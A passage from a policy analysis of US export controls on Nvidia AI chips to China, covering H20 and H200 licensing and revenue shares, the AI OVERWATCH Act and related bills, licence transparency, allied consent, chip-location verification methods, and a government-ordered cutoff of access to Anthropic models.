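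Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for CSIS, supports letting companies sell H200s but criticises officials for using their discretion over export controls to raise revenue, steer production or bargain over trade. He also argues that H200 exports do not reduce the supply of Vera Rubin to American buyers, because Nvidia makes the two products with different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory. If Howell is right, some of the supply conditions in the January rule address a problem that hardly exists.

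His claim that there is no trade-off seems too strong, since both products need advanced packaging from the same Taiwanese company, TSMC. In a later episode of ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch supported a bill to give American customers priority. He also called it ridiculous to argue for making China "addicted" to American technology.

### What the licences earned

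Two fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis disagreed about the original 15 percent share. Christopher Cytera thought China would develop its own chips whatever Washington did, so American taxpayers might as well collect some money in the meantime, which the government could then invest in areas such as defence electronics and drones. Elly Rostoum compared the arrangement to colonial-era oil concessions and said it let companies pay to get around restrictions that were supposed to protect security.

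Revenue sharing has so far raised much less than early forecasts implied. In August 2025 Nvidia said it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if political obstacles eased, which would have made a 15 percent share worth $300 million to $750 million. H20 sales were about $50 million, and Nvidia paid no share on them. Asianet Newsable reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that H200 sales could reach $10 billion a year if China accepted the chip, which would have brought the government $2.5 billion a year at a 25 percent share. Jensen Huang's figure of $100 billion for the whole Chinese market would imply $25 billion a year at the same rate.

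Nvidia's H200 sales to China were less than $1 billion in the quarter to July 2026, and its sales of licensed products from the same generation reached $2.4 billion in the following quarter. If customs taxed all of these sales at the full price, the government received at most about $850 million over the two quarters. It collects roughly that much from all sources in an hour and a half.

The sales could pick up again. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's August forecast included no data-centre revenue from China. The company then had its best quarter for licensed sales. Its November forecast again assumes no such revenue, but this time Nvidia has stopped shipping.

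Defenders also argue that Chinese sales help American companies pay for the next generation of chips. Any profitable sale does this, but Nvidia is not short of money. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, nearly 12 times its licensed sales to China.

The small receipts make revenue a weak justification for the policy. Money may still have influenced the decision, because officials agreed on the percentages when forecasts were much higher.

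### Security at a price

Critics mainly reply that, even if the licences have some of these benefits, offering to relax a control justified on security grounds for a trade concession or a fee will lead people to expect the government to relax the next control too. They expect the next request to be for a better chip. Gordon reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said the 15 percent deal would signal to China and US allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, warned that it would set a precedent for selling technology that improved China's AI.

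Analysts who spoke to Gordon in August 2025 saw the H20 deal as a one-off. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, expected the backlash to discourage further weakening of the controls. But Bessent was already calling the deal a "beta test" and asking why Washington should not expand it. Trump had also suggested that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip. Four months later he announced sales of the H200, which has more than six times the computing power of the H20.

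The critics' prediction was therefore more accurate, though they were only partly right about who would ask for better chips. Chinese companies wanted them, but Beijing reportedly sought memory for Chinese-made chips and then restricted imports of the H200. Much of the pressure for a better chip came from Nvidia, and Trump was willing to sell one.

Officials need some discretion to run any licensing system. They use it for the control's purpose when they refuse a company that might pass chips to the Chinese army, but not when they approve the same company because China has promised magnets or Nvidia has agreed to share revenue. An applicant can prepare evidence about its customers and security, and Congress can later check whether BIS applied its criteria. But the licensing rule has no test for whether a chip was worth a given quantity of magnets, so neither can check that.

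The arguments from dependence and flexibility support giving officials discretion over licences under stated criteria. Chinese developers will commit to American chips only if they expect a steady supply, and officials can keep up with technology by revising the criteria as chips improve. Neither argument requires a fee or a trade concession.

Leverage justifies using licences to obtain unrelated gains, but mainly for controls that Washington adopted as bargaining tools and described that way from the start. The revenue argument supports at most a published charge on sales that already meet the security criteria, which would leave nothing to negotiate. Huang has said that Nvidia would pay 25 percent on Blackwell chips, but that offer would not bring the sale forward if BIS set a fixed lag and applied it.

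## What could bind future licensing decisions?

BIS could publish a fixed lag and abandon it a month later, because ECRA lets it change its review policy without inviting public comment. A licensing rule is hard to bargain away only if someone outside the negotiations can enforce it or impose consequences for breaking it. Congress is the obvious candidate, and in early December 2026 it was close to acting.

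### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) on 19 December 2025, eleven days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. Under the bill's text, Congress could block a licence but would not have to approve each one, though accounts of the bill differ on this point.

In June 2026 Mast offered the bill as an amendment to the House version of the annual defence bill, and the full wording is in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Before approving the sale of a covered chip to China or another "country of concern", BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence, then wait 30 days. BIS could then issue the licence unless Congress had enacted a joint resolution blocking it within those 30 days.

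A president who wants the sale will veto a resolution against it, so opponents would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. As drafted, the resolution would have to become law within 30 days. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide whether to sign. If he used them all, Congress would have about 18 days left for two votes to pass the resolution and two more to override the veto. In summer BIS would have to wait 60 days, but the 30-day deadline for the resolution would stay the same. A resolution could specify only the buyer and the quantity and type of chip, so opponents would have to fight each licence separately.

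The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. A similar margin in both chambers would easily override a veto. But at the same meeting, the committee rejected along party lines an amendment stating that H200 sales to China endanger national security, even though it would not have restricted anything, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Members who support a review procedure may still be unwilling to vote against a sale that their party's president wants.

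David Sacks conveyed the White House's objection by sharing a post that said the bill would handicap Trump's "ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", and adding, "Correct." Representative Darrell Issa, who voted present, worried that the bill would delay chip production and suggested moving the review to the start of the application process. A 30-day wait looks short compared with the six months that Nvidia says its H200 review took. A president would lose more from being unable to promise Xi Jinping that a shipment would leave on a given date. By Schelling's reasoning, that constraint could strengthen the American position, but only if Beijing believed that Congress might block the sale.

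### What fifty years of arms-sale review suggest

Mast modelled the procedure on the Arms Export Control Act, under which Congress has reviewed major arms sales since 1976. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval and that none has blocked a sale. In 1986, though, the Senate fell only one vote short of overriding Ronald Reagan's veto of a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan had removed shoulder-fired Stingers from the package to win votes, so the resolution still changed the sale.

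Congress has most of its influence before the formal notice. The State Department shows planned arms sales to the committees in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days earlier. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold", the department generally does not proceed until they have settled the matter. An administration can drop this custom. Mast's June text copies the formal notice but not the informal stage. It is stricter than arms-sale law in one respect, because it has no emergency exception. Trump used the exception in arms-sale law in 2019 to complete about $8 billion of sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without waiting for Congress.

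The certification requirement might restrain officials more than the vote. BIS would have to certify that enforceable safeguards ensure the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that the government has no information to the contrary. It would also have to hand over its analysis. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, so certifying Tencent would require an official to sign a statement that the Pentagon had publicly contradicted. An administration could still sign, but the committees would then have the signed statement.

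The June text would also cancel existing licences for covered chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for AI competition. That strategy would have to judge whether China would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. Defenders of licensing have relied on the claim that it would since July 2025, and officials would have to support that claim in writing. But cancelling licences would also show future buyers that Congress can void them, which would make even a dependable exception harder to trust.

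### A limit that only Congress can move

The June text would require BIS to refuse every application to sell a chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more to a country of concern. This matches the ceiling in the January 2026 rule, so BIS could license H200s but not Blackwell chips. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the threshold for automatic refusal would be a TPP of 4,800, or lower if the chip has enough performance per unit of area.

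The lower limit for new chips is meant to stop companies from designing products to fall just under 21,000. Khawam thinks it succeeds, but the limits that trigger automatic refusal ignore memory bandwidth. A new chip built like the H20, with a TPP just below 2,400 and very fast memory, would therefore go to Congress for review instead of being banned.

A statutory limit binds the president as well as BIS. Under the June text, BIS could not adjust the figures until two years after the strategy reached Congress, and then only if most of the agencies on an interagency licensing committee agreed. The limit could outlast its purpose, as the 1998 satellite law did. Mast's text avoids that law's worst feature, which was that it also restricted sales to friendly countries. It would let approved American companies install chips in most other countries without a licence if they passed annual audits,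 kept at least half their computing power in the United States and had no more than 10 percent ownership from countries of concern. Those companies' access would no longer depend on BIS's discretion. Allied companies would get no such right, and BIS would only have to "consider options" for including them.

The Senate version expires sooner. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes an 18-month extension of Trump's existing ban on selling the most advanced chips. If that became law in December 2026, it would lapse around June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office, and Beijing would know when to raise the subject again. Even so, Blackwell chips would by then have been on sale for about three and a half years, whereas Trump cleared the H200 for China less than two years after its launch.

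Banks had earlier tried to make chipmakers serve American customers first. His GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the think tank FDD, argues that American firms should not have to wait behind buyers in countries of concern. The January rule included part of this idea by requiring exporters to certify that American supply was adequate. Under Mast's text, BIS would have to certify this itself. But such a requirement would block almost no sales when chips are plentiful, however dangerous the buyer.

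On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congressional leaders needed only his approval to add three bills to the defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The package includes the 18-month Blackwell ban, the 30-day window for blocking other licences and limits on remote access. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century, so the measures seem to have a good chance of becoming law. But GAIN AI had also passed the Senate before it was dropped from the final text.

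### Publishing the licences

ECRA already lets the chair or the senior minority member of the relevant committees in Congress demand BIS's records of licence applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind them. On 22 December 2025 the Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren used this power to ask for the H200 records by 12 January (Congressman Gregory Meeks's office, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). BIS released its new licensing rule the day after that deadline. The public saw the approvals only in November 2026, when Mast, the Republican chairman, published them.

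Such disclosures are irregular. The previous large release, on Huawei and SMIC, came in 2021. Between the two releases, allies, investors and rival exporters had to rely on leaks and company statements. Mast's bill would send every covered application to the committees but would not require anyone to publish it.

BIS could instead publish quarterly figures, by chip type and destination, for the number of units requested, approved and refused. Adding the number shipped would stop people confusing 880,000 approved chips with 880,000 delivered ones. Exporters would object that competitors could work out their sales. A six-month delay, like the one the National Academies panel suggested for CoCom, would largely meet that objection. Leaving out buyers' names would protect exporters further, but it would also hide the most important fact in the November release, that Tencent had received approval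 for 150,000 chips.

Publication would make favours harder to hide, though it would not stop a sale. The contrast between the two tariff-exemption programmes suggests that this may discourage favours. Scott's endorsement came two weeks after the November release, but other events may explain it. The Senate had added the Blackwell ban to its defence bill in July, and the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed also broke in November.

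### Taking the money out of the decision

A government promise to decide licences without regard to revenue would have little credibility, given how often officials have changed their account of the 25 percent. ECRA's ban on licence fees was supposed to keep revenue out of licensing decisions, but the administration collected the money as a tariff instead.

A firmer version would be a law forbidding any charge, tariff, investment pledge or shareholding as a condition of an export licence, whichever agency collected it. This would constrain the president, who set the percentage, more than it would constrain BIS. The government would lose little income, since it has received at most about $850 million from the H200 sales so far. However, the law would be hard to enforce against an unwritten bargain. If the Emirates announced an investment a week before receiving chips, it would be hard to prove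 that the investment was made in exchange for them. Neither Mast's June text nor the summary of the Senate version by Senator Jim Banks's office mentions the 25 percent tariff, so it could continue under either version.

### Giving allies a say

CoCom's members could veto each other's exceptions. A modern equivalent would require Washington to get consent from allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea before relaxing a limit it had asked them to match. An ally could then be confident that American firms would not start selling to China as soon as its own firms stopped. The United States would act more slowly, and some of its partners would have commercial interests in the outcome. South Korea, for example, might well vote for H200 sales because its companies make memory for the chip.

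The MATCH Act, the third bill in Congress's December package, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their controls. The bill is designed to bind US allies, and Faisal, in describing it, mentions no matching limit on what Washington may license.

Negotiators also softened the bill so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. The permits would give Washington one more thing to bargain over, which a ban would not have done. Some of the income at stake would belong to ASML, a Dutch company that expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year.

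### Checking where the chips are and who uses them

The remaining bill, the Chip Security Act, concerns what happens to chips after a sale. Wording proposed for the House defence bill in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips carry a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The December version reportedly allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Nvidia has begun to act on its own, saying on 30 November that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

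*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ten checks that the government or companies could introduce within about a year and rates each for effectiveness.

| What the check covers | Method | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inspection on site | High |
| Location | Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | High |
| Location | Demanding the return of randomly chosen chips | High |
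| Location | Video inspection, or a walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium |
| Location | Tracing shipping documents | Low |
| User | Checks on customers and their owners, or audits of those checks | Medium |
| Use | Audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply | Medium |
| Use | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low |

The timing method works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can only make the reply slower. The method reveals little while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse,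 so it would not have located Megaspeed's missing chips if they had never been switched on.

Inspectors can be fooled too. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged smugglers in the Supermicro case filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. They recommend testing whether the machines work. Visits are expensive, and the administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in 2027, nearly twice its 2026 budget. Avellar and Grunewald say even that would not be enough, and they favour using private auditors accredited by BIS. No such accreditation system exists yet.

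The strongest checks are all on location, and they are most useful against smuggling. But Tencent is licensed to keep its H200s in its data centres in China, so the worry is what it might do with them there. Avellar and Grunewald rate no check on use above medium. That is a problem for Mast's certification, which requires verifiable safeguards against any direct or indirect support for the Chinese military. Officials could probably never approve a large Chinese buyer if they applied that requirement strictly, but could approve anyone if they treated it as a formality.

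Verification binds buyers and exporters but cannot bind the government. A data-centre operator could prove every day that its chips had not moved and still lose its Chinese customers under a rule like the one from November 2026. Good evidence would still make it easier for BIS to offer a dependable exception if it wanted to, because breaches would be easier to detect.

### The letter about Anthropic's models

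Most of these devices restrain a government from loosening a control, but little restrains it from tightening one, as US allies discovered in June 2026. The Commerce Department's licence requirement for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly distinguish its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity*. International access to Fable resumed on 1 July.

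The AI OVERWATCH Act would not have prevented this even if it had covered models, because it gives Congress a say only over approvals. BIS could still restrict a product overnight by writing to one company. *Sovereign by necessity* recommends that countries without leading AI developers negotiate guarantees of access. Washington might, for example, promise 30 days' notice before cutting off an ally's hospitals or power companies. That would make it somewhat slower to act in an emergency, and the department reportedly acted because it feared what the models could do in a cyberattack. Without a promise of this kind, a foreign government has to assume that its access could end within days, even if it has followed the rules.

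### Would any of this have changed the H20 or H200 decisions?

| Device | H20, summer 2025 | H200, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Review by Congress | Delay until mid-September or later | Delay; Tencent hard to certify |
| Automatic refusal from a TPP of 21,000 | No change | No change |
| Automatic refusal from a TPP of 4,800 | No change | No sales |
| US buyers first | Probably no change | Depends on supply |
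| Routine publication | Earlier publicity | Earlier publicity |
| Ban on charging for licences | Probably no change | Perhaps no sales |
| Consent of allies | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Verification | No change | No change |

The H20 is harder to cover because Nvidia designed it to stay under the limits on processing performance. Mast's text would have covered it only through its memory bandwidth, which is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, far above the threshold of 1,400. If BIS had notified Congress in mid-July 2025, the summer rule would have delayed the licences until mid-September, when Beijing was already discouraging purchases. Officials would also have had to certify that the chip posed no military risk, three months after warning that it could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A ban on charging for licences would have made little difference, since Nvidia shipped the chip without paying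 the 15 percent.

Money may have mattered more to the H200 decision. Trump opened by asking for 50 percent, which suggests he might not have approved the sales without payment, though he could have had other reasons to go ahead. Of the measures in the table, only a limit of 4,800 written into law, with no waiver, would certainly have stopped the H200 sales. It would also have stopped any later president from allowing sales of the chip once it was obsolete, unless Congress changed the law.

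The December package, as reported, would instead leave H200 licences to the president, subject to a resolution that he could veto, and bar him from licensing Blackwell chips until about June 2028. Research on reputation suggests that people who see a concession learn most about closely related decisions. If so, a binding limit would change their expectations most if it applied to the next chip.
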